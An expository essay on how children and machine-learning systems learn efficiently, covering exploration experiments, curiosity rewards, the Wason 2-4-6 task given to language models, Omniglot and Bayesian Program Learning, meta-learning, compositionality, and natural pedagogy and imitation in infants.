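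The best test depends on which hypotheses the learner considers. A learner who assumes the rule is disjunctive has only six hypotheses. Testing one object then yields 1 bit of information and testing a pair yields 0.65, so it makes sense to test the objects one at a time. But if the rule is conjunctive, none of those tests will light the machine.

### What children choose to explore

Young children are poor at designing experiments and tend to change several things at once. In *Serious fun*, Schulz and Bonawitz (2007) investigated whether children's play could still produce useful evidence. They showed 64 preschoolers, aged four and five, a box with two levers. For 16 of them, the experimenter and the child always pressed the levers at the same moment, and a toy duck and a straw puppet popped up together, so these children couldn't tell which lever controlled which toy. The other 48 also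 saw the levers work separately. Every child then had a minute to play alone with this box and a new one.

Children usually prefer a new toy. Of the three groups that had seen the levers work separately, two played longer with the new box and one played equally with both. The children who had only seen the levers move together played longer with the old box. Of these 16 children, 12 (75%) pressed each lever separately at least once, compared with 31% to 50% in the other groups.

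The children thus played more with the box they could still learn something about. If each lever works one toy, a child who has seen only joint presses has two hypotheses about which lever works which toy. Pressing one lever gives that child 1 bit of information, but gives none to a child who has already seen the levers work separately. However, the children who had seen only joint presses also spent longer with the box, which gave them more chances to press the levers separately. Schulz and Bonawitz didn't test whether the children learned which lever did what, and most of the children were science museum visitors.

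Infants explore more when an event contradicts what they expect. Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, tested 110 infants aged 11 months. In one event, an object rolled down a ramp behind a screen. The experimenter then removed the screen to show either that a wall had stopped the object or that the object had apparently passed through the wall. Afterward, the infants had a minute to play with that object and a new one.

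Infants who had seen an impossible event preferred the object involved, while the others had no preference. The type of event also affected what they did with the object. Compared with infants who had seen a possible version of the same event, those who had seen an object pass through a wall banged it more than they dropped it. Those who had seen an object float in mid-air dropped it more than they banged it, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Each group had only ten infants.

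Surprise also affected what infants learned. In another experiment, the researchers moved the object up and down while playing a sound, such as a squeak, from a hidden place. Only infants who had seen an impossible event showed signs of connecting the sound with the object. When the researchers paired the sound with a different object, infants who had seen an impossible event didn't learn the connection, so a general rise in alertness can't explain the result.

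This is some of the best evidence that core knowledge helps infants learn, because their expectations about objects influenced which object they learned about. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* explains that researchers still disagree about whether infants look longer at impossible events out of curiosity or because of the events' appearance. Appearance alone is a less convincing explanation for why infants bang one object and drop another. The follow-up studies on the Lab for Child Development's *Surprise-Induced Learning* page, including one from 2025 on social expectations, come from Feigenson's own group, so a large independent replication would be valuable.

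Infants don't see objects pass through walls outside the lab, so everyday learning must depend on milder surprises. Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe an experiment by Sim and Xu in which 13-month-olds saw two boxes of balls in many colours. An experimenter seemed to draw balls at random and got a mixture from one box but only a single colour from the other. The infants later spent more time touching and reaching into the box that had produced the unlikely sample.

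Alison Gopnik, who co-invented the blicket detector, argues that children often change their theories because of what they do to investigate a surprise (*Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, Conversations with Tyler, 2025). She describes her young son with a spoon and a whole avocado, banging it and turning it over instead of eating it. She guesses that such play is much more systematic than it looks, and would like to test this with recordings from cameras worn by babies.

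### Choosing a test or watching someone else's

Exploration might help simply because it produces better evidence. Samiei and colleagues separated this from other benefits of choosing by dividing 306 people into three equal groups. The first group, the adults whose scores appear in the previous section, explored by choosing their own tests. Each person in the second group watched one explorer's tests and results. People in the third group proposed tests but saw the results of an explorer's tests instead of their own.

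| Conjunctive rule, 51 adults in each group | Chose tests and saw the results | Watched an explorer's tests | Proposed tests but saw an explorer's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified exactly the right objects | 69% | 45% | 12% |
| Chose the right rule | 82% | 69% | 57% |

The explorers and the people who watched them saw the same evidence, so better tests can't explain why the explorers did better. Samiei and colleagues suggest that explorers choose tests that bear on their own hypotheses, while the people watching may be considering different ones. The explorers could also stop when they felt ready, and they may have paid more attention.

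The 12% is harder to interpret. It is not far above the 6% expected from guessing among all 16 possible sets of objects. Samiei and colleagues conclude that choosing a test helps only if the learner sees its result. But anyone who took an explorer's result as the answer to their own test would have been misled, so confusing evidence may partly explain the low score.

Choosing their own tests may also explain why adults did much better with conjunctive rules here than in the experiment by Lucas and colleagues. But they needed many tests. Samiei and colleagues count 32 hypotheses at the start, because they allow for any number of nexioms, and at 1 bit per test, five tests would narrow these to one. Successful explorers averaged 11 tests. The average for all explorers was 9.6, so the unsuccessful ones averaged only about six before stopping.

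Samiei and colleagues concluded that language models still lag behind the best human explorers, although GPT-5 did better than the average adult with conjunctive rules. They based this partly on a comparison with six "top" adults for each rule, chosen because they had made no mistakes, so no model could have scored higher than that group.

The claim also rests on efficiency. The top adults averaged 8.5 tests with conjunctive rules, and GPT-5 averaged 10.4 when it succeeded. But DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini averaged only 8.0 and 7.5 tests when they succeeded, and they solved just eight and six of their 24 conjunctive puzzles. A low number of tests can reflect stopping too early as well as choosing tests well. The models chose their own tests in all 288 attempts, so the study can't show whether doing so helps them.

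Gopnik, a co-author of the study, said in her 2025 interview that she would be impressed if AI models designed experiments that revealed something new about the world. GPT-5 partly met that standard, since it chose its own tests and interpreted them correctly, but the researchers already knew the answer.

### Tests that can prove a guess wrong

People often test a guess in ways that are unlikely to disprove it. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fitted a hidden rule, and asked them to find the rule by proposing other sets of three. Suppose someone guesses that the numbers must go up by two and proposes 8, 10 and 12. The answer is yes under both this guess and the real rule, which is that the numbers must increase. Proposing 1, 2 and 3 would disprove the guess.

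Only six of the 29 participants announced the right rule on their first try, although 21 found it eventually. Those six had proposed 1.79 sets that didn't fit their current guess for every set that did, compared with 0.24 for people whose first announcement was wrong.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, ran a similar game with 11 language models, counting the same model with and without reasoning as two. Each model played 80 games of up to 45 turns. Success rates ranged from 6% to 73% across models. Every model proposed more sets that fitted its guess than sets that broke it, and the ratio of breaking to fitting sets ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. Models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often.

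A test that fits the guess can still be useful. If someone guesses "increasing numbers" and the real rule is "numbers that go up by two", 1, 5 and 9 fits the guess but gets a no, which disproves the guess. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this, and mostly used broad rules so that Wason's measure would be appropriate. Information gain is a better general measure because it depends on how many hypotheses a result would rule out, whether or not the test fits the current guess.

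The ratio also explains only part of the models' success. With reasoning switched on, the largest Qwen3 model solved 41% of games instead of 33%, even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The two smaller Qwen3 models showed the same pattern. Reasoning evidently helped in some way other than making the models seek evidence against their guesses.

Two techniques that psychologists developed for people also helped. In the first, the model was instructed to take a property of its last set of numbers and propose a set with the opposite property. In the second, it was instructed to find two rules at once, one for the sets that fit and one for the sets that don't. For the six models that used reasoning, these techniques raised average success from 42% to 56%. For the five without reasoning, average success rose from 19% to 25% with the first technique but fell to 13% with the second.

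Jhaveri and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models on examples of tests produced under the first instruction. The trained models did better at the number game and at a version of the blicket test without needing the instruction. The smaller model also got better at correcting itself in mathematics. Given up to five more attempts after a wrong answer, it solved 60% of the problems from a 2025 competition, up from 33% before the training. The larger model's improvement was not statistically significant.

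These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may choose better tests. The results suggest that part of the weakness was a habit that examples could change. Jhaveri and colleagues didn't have to give the models a new reward for exploring.

### Rewards that come from inside the learner

The language models in these experiments explored because they were told to find a rule, whereas the children in Schulz and Bonawitz's study were told only that they could play. A learner without instructions needs an internal reward that makes exploring worthwhile even when it brings no food, points or praise.

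One candidate is prediction error. A learner that finds surprise rewarding will seek out things it can't yet predict. This works in the example with 12 hypotheses, where one object has a one in four chance of lighting the machine, and that less likely result is also the more informative one. But when chance is involved, a result can be surprising without being informative. Nobody can predict the toss of a fair coin, however many tosses they have watched. *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* notes that infants interested only in surprise could get stuck watching something like the pattern of raindrops.

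Learning progress avoids this trap by rewarding a fall in prediction error. Suppose a baby's predictions are wrong 5% of the time for a familiar rattle, 90% for a flickering screen and 80% for a new toy. After some practice, its error for the toy falls to 60%, while the others stay the same. A baby that seeks prediction error will watch the screen, while one that seeks learning progress will play with the toy. Seeking learning progress would explain why infants prefer to look at things that are neither too simple nor too complex, although other theories could explain it too. The disadvantage is that a learner has to try something for a while before it knows whether it is making progress.

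A third possibility is empowerment, which rewards a learner for being able to control what happens. If each action always has the same result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the learner can produce. Two levers that each work one toy can produce four outcomes (no toy, the duck, the puppet or both), so empowerment is log₂(4) = 2 bits. If the levers do nothing, or the toys pop up at random, empowerment is 0 bits because the learner's actions don't affect the outcome.

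Eunice Yiu and three colleagues reported in 2025 that children and adults are sensitive to how controllable things are when they investigate causes. This fits empowerment, a drive to gain control over the environment, but a learner with only that drive would have little reason to watch the weather or the stars.

### Curiosity in simulated robots

In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) directly tested an internal reward. They trained simulated robots, each with two wheels and an arm, to follow commands such as "touch the top yellow pillar". Six actions, six colours and five shapes gave 180 possible commands. The robots trained on 60 of these, and the researchers tested them on the other 120.

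Every robot earned a reward for doing what the command said and for varying its movements. Some also earned a curiosity reward, which depended on how much each new observation changed the robot's estimate of its situation. If p is the estimate before the observation and q is the estimate after it, the size of the change is

D(q‖p) = Σ q log₂(q/p).

When an observation reduces N equally likely hypotheses to a smaller number, this formula gives log₂(N before / N after), the same information gain as above. It also works when some hypotheses are more likely than others. An unexpected observation earns the robot nothing unless it changes the robot's estimate, although Herald Business, reporting on the study's publication in *Science Advances* in 2026, described the reward as points for wrong predictions.

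After 60,000 attempts, the most curious robots carried out 85.1% of the commands they hadn't trained on, compared with 41% for the robots without curiosity. With twice the training, the robots without curiosity reached 80.8%. Curiosity therefore roughly halved the experience the robots needed, but it made little difference to what they could eventually learn. Tinker and colleagues conclude that curiosity isn't strictly necessary.

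The comparison is useful because it changed the reward but kept the robot and its tasks the same. However, some of the benefit may depend on having a teacher who describes the robot's accidental successes. A tutor's voice named whatever the robot had just achieved, even if the command had asked for something else, and the most curious robots also earned a reward for hearing something informative from the tutor. The robots' small world also contained nothing like a flickering screen, so the study can't show whether this form of curiosity would get stuck on noise.

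### Whether evolved rewards are the missing ingredient

Some researchers think that evolution has given people many internal rewards besides curiosity, and that AI systems learn inefficiently because they lack them. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued for a version of this view in a December 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks AI researchers have paid too little attention to the brain's learning objectives, and that evolution may have given different parts of the brain different objectives at different ages. An inborn interest in faces, for instance, would lead a baby to collect the data it needs to learn about people.

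Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had discussed related ideas with Patel a month earlier. He suggested that emotions help people judge how well they are doing long before they see the result, and he found it mysterious that evolution could specify a desire as abstract as wanting other people's good opinion. But he pointed out that people also learn quickly in areas too recent for evolution to have prepared them, such as mathematics and programming, which suggested to him that people may simply have a better way of learning.

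The robot experiment supports only a modest version of the idea. Changing the reward halved the experience the robots needed, but language models train on at least a thousand times as many words as a child hears. A richer set of rewards might save more, but Tinker and colleagues tested only one kind. Their curious robots still needed 60,000 attempts, which the researchers describe as slow. The robots also lacked the expectations about objects and causes that people start with.

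Internal rewards can lead a learner to better data, as the children's interest in the ambiguous box did, and may also affect how much a learner learns from the same data. The infants in Stahl and Feigenson's study all saw equally long demonstrations of the sound, but only those who had just seen something impossible showed signs of learning from it. If curiosity caused that difference, a theory that treats curiosity only as a way of collecting data is incomplete.

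The experiments with language models can't show whether models lack such drives, because the researchers always told the models there was a rule to find. A better test would be to ask a model only to make a machine work, then give it time to continue. The preschoolers in Kosoy and colleagues' experiment kept experimenting after they had lit their detector, but they too had been asked to find out how it worked. A model that kept experimenting without being asked to do so would be showing something closer to curiosity.

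## Compositional concepts and learning to learn

Tinker and colleagues' robots could follow new commands that combined familiar actions, colours and shapes. This is an example of compositionality, which means building new concepts from known parts and relations.

Some simple arithmetic shows how it could save data. Suppose a learner knows ten parts and three ways of joining two of them. If order matters and a part can appear twice, it can represent

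10 × 10 × 3 = 300

two-part concepts. Suppose also that each part or relation takes five examples to learn, and so does each whole concept if the learner starts from scratch. The 13 parts and relations then take 65 examples, while learning the 300 concepts separately takes 1,500. An eleventh part costs five more examples and adds 63 concepts.

Composition reduces the data a learner needs only if the concepts share parts. It also requires more computation, because the learner has to search for the right combination. With five parts in a row, there are 10⁵ × 3⁴, or 8.1 million, combinations.

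### Handwritten characters as programs

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) applied this idea to handwriting in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*. They collected Omniglot, a set of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, with their pen strokes recorded. Their model, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), represents each character as a short program for drawing it.

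To invent a character, BPL goes through three steps:

1. It chooses how many strokes the character has and how many small movements make up each stroke.
2. It picks the movements from a library, with each choice depending on the one before.
3. It decides where each stroke begins, which can be at the start of an earlier stroke, at its end, somewhere along it, or in a separate place.

Running the program draws one example of the character. Small random changes to the movements and the overall shape make every example slightly different.

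To recognise a character, BPL works backwards and searches for programs that could have produced the image. If ψ is the program, θ one particular drawing and I the image, then

P(ψ, θ, I) = P(ψ) P(θ | ψ) P(I | θ).

The three terms measure how plausible the character is, how plausible the drawing is as an example of it, and how well the ink matches the image. BPL learned these probabilities from 30 alphabets, and the researchers tested it on others.

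In the main test, people and models saw one image of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet. Guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. The researchers also retrained some models on only five alphabets, since most people know only one or a few. *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), a progress report by the same researchers, added a prototypical network, which had trained on many small problems of the same kind as the test.

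| Errors (percent) | Trained on 30 alphabets | Trained on five alphabets (two different sets) |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3 | 4.0 and 4.3 |
| Siamese network (compares two images) | 8.0 | not tested |
| Standard image network | 13.5 | 22.3 and 24.0 |
| Prototypical network | 13.7 | 29.3 and 30.8 |

People made 4.5% errors without any of this training. They might have done better with more time or a reward for accuracy.

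BPL's error rate rose to 14.0% when the researchers allowed only one stroke per character, which removed compositionality, and to 11.0% when they disrupted what it had learned about how examples of the same character vary. These comparisons are good evidence that both ingredients help, because the rest of the model stayed the same. The comparison with neural networks is less controlled, because BPL learned from recorded pen strokes as well as images, and its designers had built in the fact that characters come from a moving pen.

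BPL could also draw new examples of a character. Judges who compared its drawings with people's identified the machine 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The rate rose to 65% when the model lacked compositionality. Judges who watched videos of the drawing process identified BPL 59% of the time.

By 2019 one network had reached an error rate of 1.5% on the recognition test, helped by training on rotated and distorted copies of the training characters. But nobody had tried a new system on all five Omniglot tasks, which include inventing characters in the style of an alphabet.

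BPL misses some of the structure that people see in characters, such as symmetry and parallel lines. Extending it to other concepts would mean finding suitable parts and relations for each domain. Researchers have since written program-like theories of whole games, which a later section describes.

### The shape bias in word learning

BPL learned from its training alphabets what characters are generally like. Children seem to learn something similar about names. A young child who hears a new name for an object tends to extend the name to other objects of the same shape, paying less attention to size, colour or texture. This shape bias is an example of an overhypothesis, and it can let a child recognise other cups after hearing just one named.

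In 2002 Linda Smith and colleagues tested whether children can learn this bias from the names they hear. Over several weeks, 17-month-olds played with unfamiliar objects and heard their names. Objects with the same name always had the same shape. The toddlers began to apply new names to objects of the same shape, and they also learned object names faster outside the laboratory. The study was small, but it is unusually direct evidence that an acquired bias speeds up later learning, because the researchers provided the experience that taught the bias.

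Neural networks can acquire a shape bias too. *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (Qiu and Leong, 2026) cites a 2018 study in which simple networks acquired one from only three or four examples, and the bias predicted how efficiently they later learned.

Qiu and Leong compared 24 children aged five to seven with image networks on made-up categories, each defined by shape, size or pattern. The children saw six pairs of objects for six seconds each, and the experimenter named the category for one, three or all six pairs. The children then picked out new members of the category. The table shows results for the easier version, in which objects from different categories differed only in the feature that mattered.

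| Correct (percent) | Children, one labelled pair | Children, six labelled pairs | Networks, one labelled pair | Networks, six labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100 | 96 | 53 | 80 |
| Pattern | 100 | 100 | 68 | 90 |
| Size | 69 | 100 | 91 | 90 |

Across the whole experiment, extra labels didn't reliably help the children. With one label they already did very well on shape, the feature that the networks found hardest. But their bias toward shape hurt their performance on size. When other features varied as well, they scored only 48% on size categories even with six labelled pairs, while the networks scored 100%.

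The comparison wasn't fully equal. For unlabelled pairs, the networks learned whether the two objects belonged to the same category, whereas the children only heard "Look at these!" The children's score counted the category members they found, while the networks' score counted every image. Each of the children's figures comes from only about eight children. These children already had years of experience with named objects, so the result shows how useful a bias is once a learner has it, but not how much experience they needed to acquire it.

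### Training a starting point

Meta-learning algorithms are designed to give networks this kind of head start. One of the best known is model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017. It searches for initial weights from which a network can learn any task of a certain kind in a few training steps.

MAML uses two loops. In the inner loop, a copy of the network starts from the current initial weights and trains briefly on one task. In the outer loop, the algorithm tests the copy on new examples of that task, then adjusts the initial weights so that the next copy would do better after the same brief training.

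A network with a single weight, w, shows how this differs from ordinary training. Suppose the error on task A is w² and the error on task B is 2(w − 3)². One training step subtracts a quarter of the error's slope from w.

| Starting weight | Total error before training | Error on A after one step | Error on B after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| w = 0 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary training on both tasks together would give w = 2, where the total error is lowest. MAML would give w = 0, which does worse at first but lets the network solve either task exactly after one step.

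### Distilling a prior into a network

*Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025) used MAML to give a network a particular inductive bias. It concerns formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. One such language contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on.

The researchers started with a Bayesian model that builds rules from a few basic operations, such as joining and repeating, and gives simpler rules a higher probability. They drew thousands of languages from this model and used MAML to train an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time. Then they tested the LSTM on 56 languages it hadn't seen.

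The network needed almost as few examples as an earlier Bayesian learner. An identical network without meta-learning needed about ten times as many. The Bayesian learner took between a minute and seven days to learn one language, while the network took at most two and a half minutes. This speed made it practical to train the network on 8.5 million words of parents' speech to children, which would have been too much for the Bayesian learner. The network learned some aspects of English grammar better than a standard network did.

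*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) disputes that McCoy and Griffiths's network acquired a Bayesian prior. Well and colleagues argue that MAML only gave the network a good starting point, because a prior influences a learner throughout training and nothing in the network's later training held it to simple rules. McCoy and Griffiths had trained the network on each language for only 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues continued the training, the network increasingly memorised its examples and got worse at predicting new strings.

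They also criticised the test, which considered only the 25 most common strings in each language. In one language, each string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 of these strings with at most 16 As, the network scored perfectly on the original test, but it could predict where a string should end only up to 38 As. With 100,000 training strings, it reached 45. The Bayesian learner had found the rule, which works for any number of As.

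The reduction in data still holds despite this criticism, because the standard network was evaluated on the same test and needed far more examples. But the criticism shows that a network can learn quickly and do well on common cases without learning the rule behind them.

The network may also not have needed thousands of languages. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, found that meta-training on a single formal language could help as much as training on 5,000, if learning that language helped the network develop a useful mechanism such as a counter. On this view, meta-learning gives the network mechanisms it can reuse rather than a preference for simple rules.

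### Whether composition requires explicit symbols

Psychologists and philosophers were arguing about composition in neural networks long before MAML. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can understand certain combinations of ideas can also understand related ones. A child who has learned "skip" can understand "skip backwards" without further examples. A system with explicit symbols gets this ability from its rules, which apply to any symbol of the right kind. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought neural networks lacked this ability and so weren't plausible models of the mind.

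Some critics replied that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed, and others that more sophisticated networks could be systematic. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) tested both replies with an invented language. Some of its words stood for coloured circles and others for operations, such as repeating a circle three times. Twenty-five people saw 14 examples and then had to interpret ten new instructions.

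People gave the exact answer 80.7% of the time. Many of their errors followed a pattern, such as treating every word as the name of one circle. The network was an ordinary transformer, the type behind today's language models. Lake and Baroni had trained it on 100,000 small problems, each with its own invented grammar. After seeing the same 14 examples as people, it used in-context learning to give the exact answer 82.4% of the time.

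The network thus showed that systematic behaviour doesn't require built-in symbols. Its errors resembled people's, but this is less informative because Lake and Baroni had deliberately included such errors in its training. A symbolic model with the same human biases predicted people's answers about as well, so the experiment can't show which kind of system people have.

*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans and neural networks* describes similar results on a task with colours and animals. After meta-learning, a network could handle combinations that were missing from its examples. Like people, it did better when examples of the same kind were grouped than when they were mixed.

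Training may produce something like symbols inside a network. In *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, Abigail Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026) used MAML to prepare networks for tasks such as producing two alternating numbers. Transformers with random initial weights still failed this task after five training steps, but those prepared with MAML learned it in one step from 100 sequences.

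The researchers then treated all of a trained network's weights as one long list of numbers, θ, and did arithmetic with these lists. For example, they calculated

θ(1, 5) + θ(2, 6) − θ(2, 5),

where θ(1, 5) is the weights of a network trained to alternate 1 and 5. If the weights have separate components for the first and second numbers, the 2s and 5s cancel, and the result should alternate 1 and 6. It did, although nobody had trained a network on that pair. Across 100 such combinations, the transformers had a perfect average score.

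On more complicated tasks, the arithmetic worked less consistently. When sequences depended on whether a number appeared an odd or even number of times, transformers averaged 0.79 out of 1, even with the most favourable task description. Networks trained on the same data in the ordinary way generally did worse. The arithmetic failed completely when the researchers combined weights from different MAML starting points, so each network had its own version of the structure. Tenenbaum and McCoy acknowledge that they haven't shown that this structure causes the fast learning.

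These results counter the claim that networks can't be systematic, but the networks are reliable only on problems similar to those in their training. On two standard benchmarks, Lake and Baroni's method cut the error rate to below 1% when the new element was a word, but got every answer wrong when the output was longer than in training or the sentence had a new, more complex structure. Lake and Baroni also reported early signs that GPT-4 had trouble with systematicity, though we can't infer much about current models from a 2023 result.

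Symbolic models have different weaknesses. Their designers have to choose the basic parts, as they did with BPL's pen strokes, and searching the combinations can take too long for a language as large as English. A purely rule-based model also fails to reproduce the errors people make. Griffiths and colleagues (2024) argue that Bayesian models and neural networks are complementary because they describe the mind at different levels. A learner could behave as if it preferred simple rules while its brain stored no explicit rules. Lake and colleagues likewise thought that engineers could build composition, causality and learning to learn into neural networks.

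It is harder to explain where a child would get enough practice. Lake and Baroni note that children aren't born with an adult's ability to combine operations, and that this ability changes between infancy and preschool. Everyday life might train it, since children constantly meet new words and have to combine them with familiar ones. But children don't practise on 100,000 invented grammars, and Lake and Baroni acknowledge that their training procedure isn't a realistic account of development.

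## Imitation and natural pedagogy

A child can often learn a skill from someone who already has it instead of practising at length. After watching someone open a milk carton once, a toddler may know how to open milk cartons in general.

The toddler still has to work out what to learn from the demonstration. It involved one particular carton, kitchen and person, and only some of the person's movements mattered. A single observation doesn't show which of these details will apply to the next carton.

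### Signals that mark teaching

Csibra and Gergely (2009) proposed in *Natural pedagogy* that humans are adapted to pass on general knowledge through communication. On their hypothesis, adults signal that a lesson is meant for the child, and the child takes what follows as applying generally. They think this matters most for tools and customs whose purpose or workings a learner can't see.

*Meaning as mentalization* lists three such signals: eye contact, the sing-song speech that adults use with babies, and taking turns with the baby. Babies may recognise them by four or five months. Newborns already prefer faces that look straight at them, and they prefer sing-song speech even if their parents are deaf.

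After such a signal, a baby expects the adult to refer to something and follows the adult's gaze or pointing to find it. Unless something suggests otherwise, the baby then assumes the information also applies to other objects of the same kind and to other people.

Csibra and Gergely support this with an experiment on nine-month-olds' memory. An adult either reached for an object or addressed the baby and pointed at it. A screen then hid the object for five seconds. When the adult had reached, babies noticed if the object had moved but not if a different one had replaced it. When the adult had pointed, they noticed a replacement but not a move. An object's appearance helps a baby recognise others of its kind, while its current position doesn't, so the babies who saw the pointing seem to have remembered what would generalise.

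This bias can also mislead babies. Those who have repeatedly found a toy in one container often keep searching there after watching an adult hide it in another. They made this error much less often when the adult hid the toy without eye contact or other signals. Csibra and Gergely suggest that babies mistake the hiding game for a lesson about where such toys belong.

A simpler explanation is that eye contact and sing-song speech just get a baby's attention. In 2008 Atsushi Senju and Csibra found that six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze after these signals but not after an animation drew their attention to her face. *Learning Process of Gaze Following* notes that researchers have since replicated this result with babies in Vanuatu. But in *Is ostension any more than attention?* (2014), Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues found that six-month-olds also followed the gaze of an adult who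 shivered while looking down and made no eye contact. Babies therefore don't need a teaching signal to follow someone's gaze. Attention doesn't explain the memory experiment so easily, since more attention should have helped babies remember the object's position as well as its appearance.

Some anthropologists object that parents in many traditional societies hardly teach at all, which would be odd if humans were adapted to teach. Csibra and Gergely reply that formal lessons and spoken explanations are rare in these societies, but demonstrations are not. One study they cite, of the Kpelle people of West Africa, concluded that parents didn't teach directly, even though it described many demonstrations and apprenticeships.

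### Copying a strange action

In 2002 György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király had 14-month-olds watch an adult light a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Her hands were free in front of some babies, while others saw her using both hands to hold a blanket around herself, as if she were cold. A week later, 69% of the babies who had seen free hands touched the lamp with their heads, compared with 21% of those who had seen occupied hands. The groups were small, with 13 and 14 babies.

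The researchers argued that babies expect people to act efficiently. If an adult uses her head instead of her free hands, babies would infer that she must have a reason, so the action is worth copying. If her hands are occupied, she has no better option, but babies can use their own hands. This reasoning would be a form of inverse planning.

In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely later criticised this explanation because it could account for either result. One could say that babies who didn't copy the action had judged it inefficient, and that those who copied it had assumed there was a hidden reason for it. The researchers proposed instead that babies copied the action because the adult seemed to be teaching them how to use the lamp. In a new experiment, 14-month-olds copied the head touch when the adult had communicated with them, but not when they had merely watched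 her act.

Other researchers have reproduced the difference between free and occupied hands several times, but they disagree about its cause. *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* (Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues, 2012) argues that the blanket distracted the babies. When babies had five minutes to get used to the blanket, about 70% copied the head touch even though the adult's hands were occupied, according to a Max Planck Society press release.

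Another explanation is that babies copy what their bodies can easily do. A baby has to lean on the table to bend down to a lamp, so the action is easier to copy from an adult whose hands are also on the table. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (2017) describes a test in which the adult's hands rested on two balls on the table. Babies copied her most in this condition and one other, even though her hands were occupied. The paper's own experiment found no evidence that babies reasoned about efficiency. Similarly, when an adult in *Human Toddlers’ Attempts to Match Two Simple Behaviors* hit a cup with her elbow although her hands were free, 14-month-olds used their hands instead of copying her.

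The head-touch study is therefore weak evidence that babies reason about why someone chose an action. The evidence that babies copy more when an adult addresses them is better. Several studies have found this effect, although closer attention could also explain it.

### Over-imitation

Older children often copy actions that plainly do nothing, which psychologists call over-imitation. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. Some of the demonstrated actions were useless. When a transparent box made this visible, the chimpanzees tended to skip those actions, but the children still copied them.

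Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil reported in 2007 that children kept copying an adult's unnecessary actions even after a direct warning not to. They argued that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as causes of the result. Ben Kenward's 2012 study supports a different explanation. Preschoolers copied actions they had already discovered to be unnecessary, apparently because they thought the actions ought to be done. Király and colleagues favour a similar view, in which children learn customs along with techniques. Both explanations may be right, since a child can't easily tell whether a puzzling step is a cause, a custom or a mistake.

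Copying everything can also save data. Suppose a recipe has six steps and a child doesn't know which ones matter. A child who copies all six gets a good result the first time, though some of the effort may be wasted. Finding the unnecessary steps by leaving out one at a time would take six more attempts, and some of these would fail. A chimpanzee that leaves out steps with no visible effect does well with a transparent box, but it would do badly with a recipe because it can't see the chemistry.

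### Reasoning about the teacher's choice

Copying makes use of what a teacher does, but a learner can also learn from what the teacher leaves out. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, modelled this with two rules. The teacher prefers examples that would make the learner more confident in the truth:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ [P_learner(h | d)]^α.

Here h is what the teacher wants to teach and d is the example. If α is 0, the teacher picks at random among the true examples, and a larger α means a more careful choice. The learner applies Bayes' rule, but assumes that the example came from such a teacher:

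P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) P(h).

Suppose a toy squeaks and is equally likely to have a hidden light or not. Someone demonstrates only the squeak. If there is no light, this is all that anyone could have shown. If there is a light, an accidental demonstration would miss it half the time, so the probability that the toy only squeaks is

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.67.

Suppose a child watches an adult make a toy squeak and thinks the toy is equally likely to have a light or not. If it has one, an adult who isn't teaching might fail to show it half the time, so the probability that the toy has no light rises to 0.67. A helpful teacher might fail to show it only one time in ten, which raises the probability to 0.91. The child therefore learns more from the same squeak if the demonstration was a lesson.

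The two rules also explain why a helpful teacher would rarely hide the light. A learner who sees only an accidental squeak gives the light a probability of 1/3, while one who sees the light is certain of it. If α is 1, as in the paper, a teacher who knows this shows only the squeak with probability (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 1/4. A learner who expects this and is shown only the squeak becomes more confident that there is no light, which gives the teacher even more reason to show the light when there is one.

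| Rounds of reasoning | Chance that the teacher hides an existing light | Learner's confidence that there is no light |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accidental demonstration) | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 1/10 | 0.91 |

After enough rounds, the learner becomes practically certain that there is no light. Shafto and colleagues claim only that people's conclusions resemble this result, not that people consciously go through the rounds.

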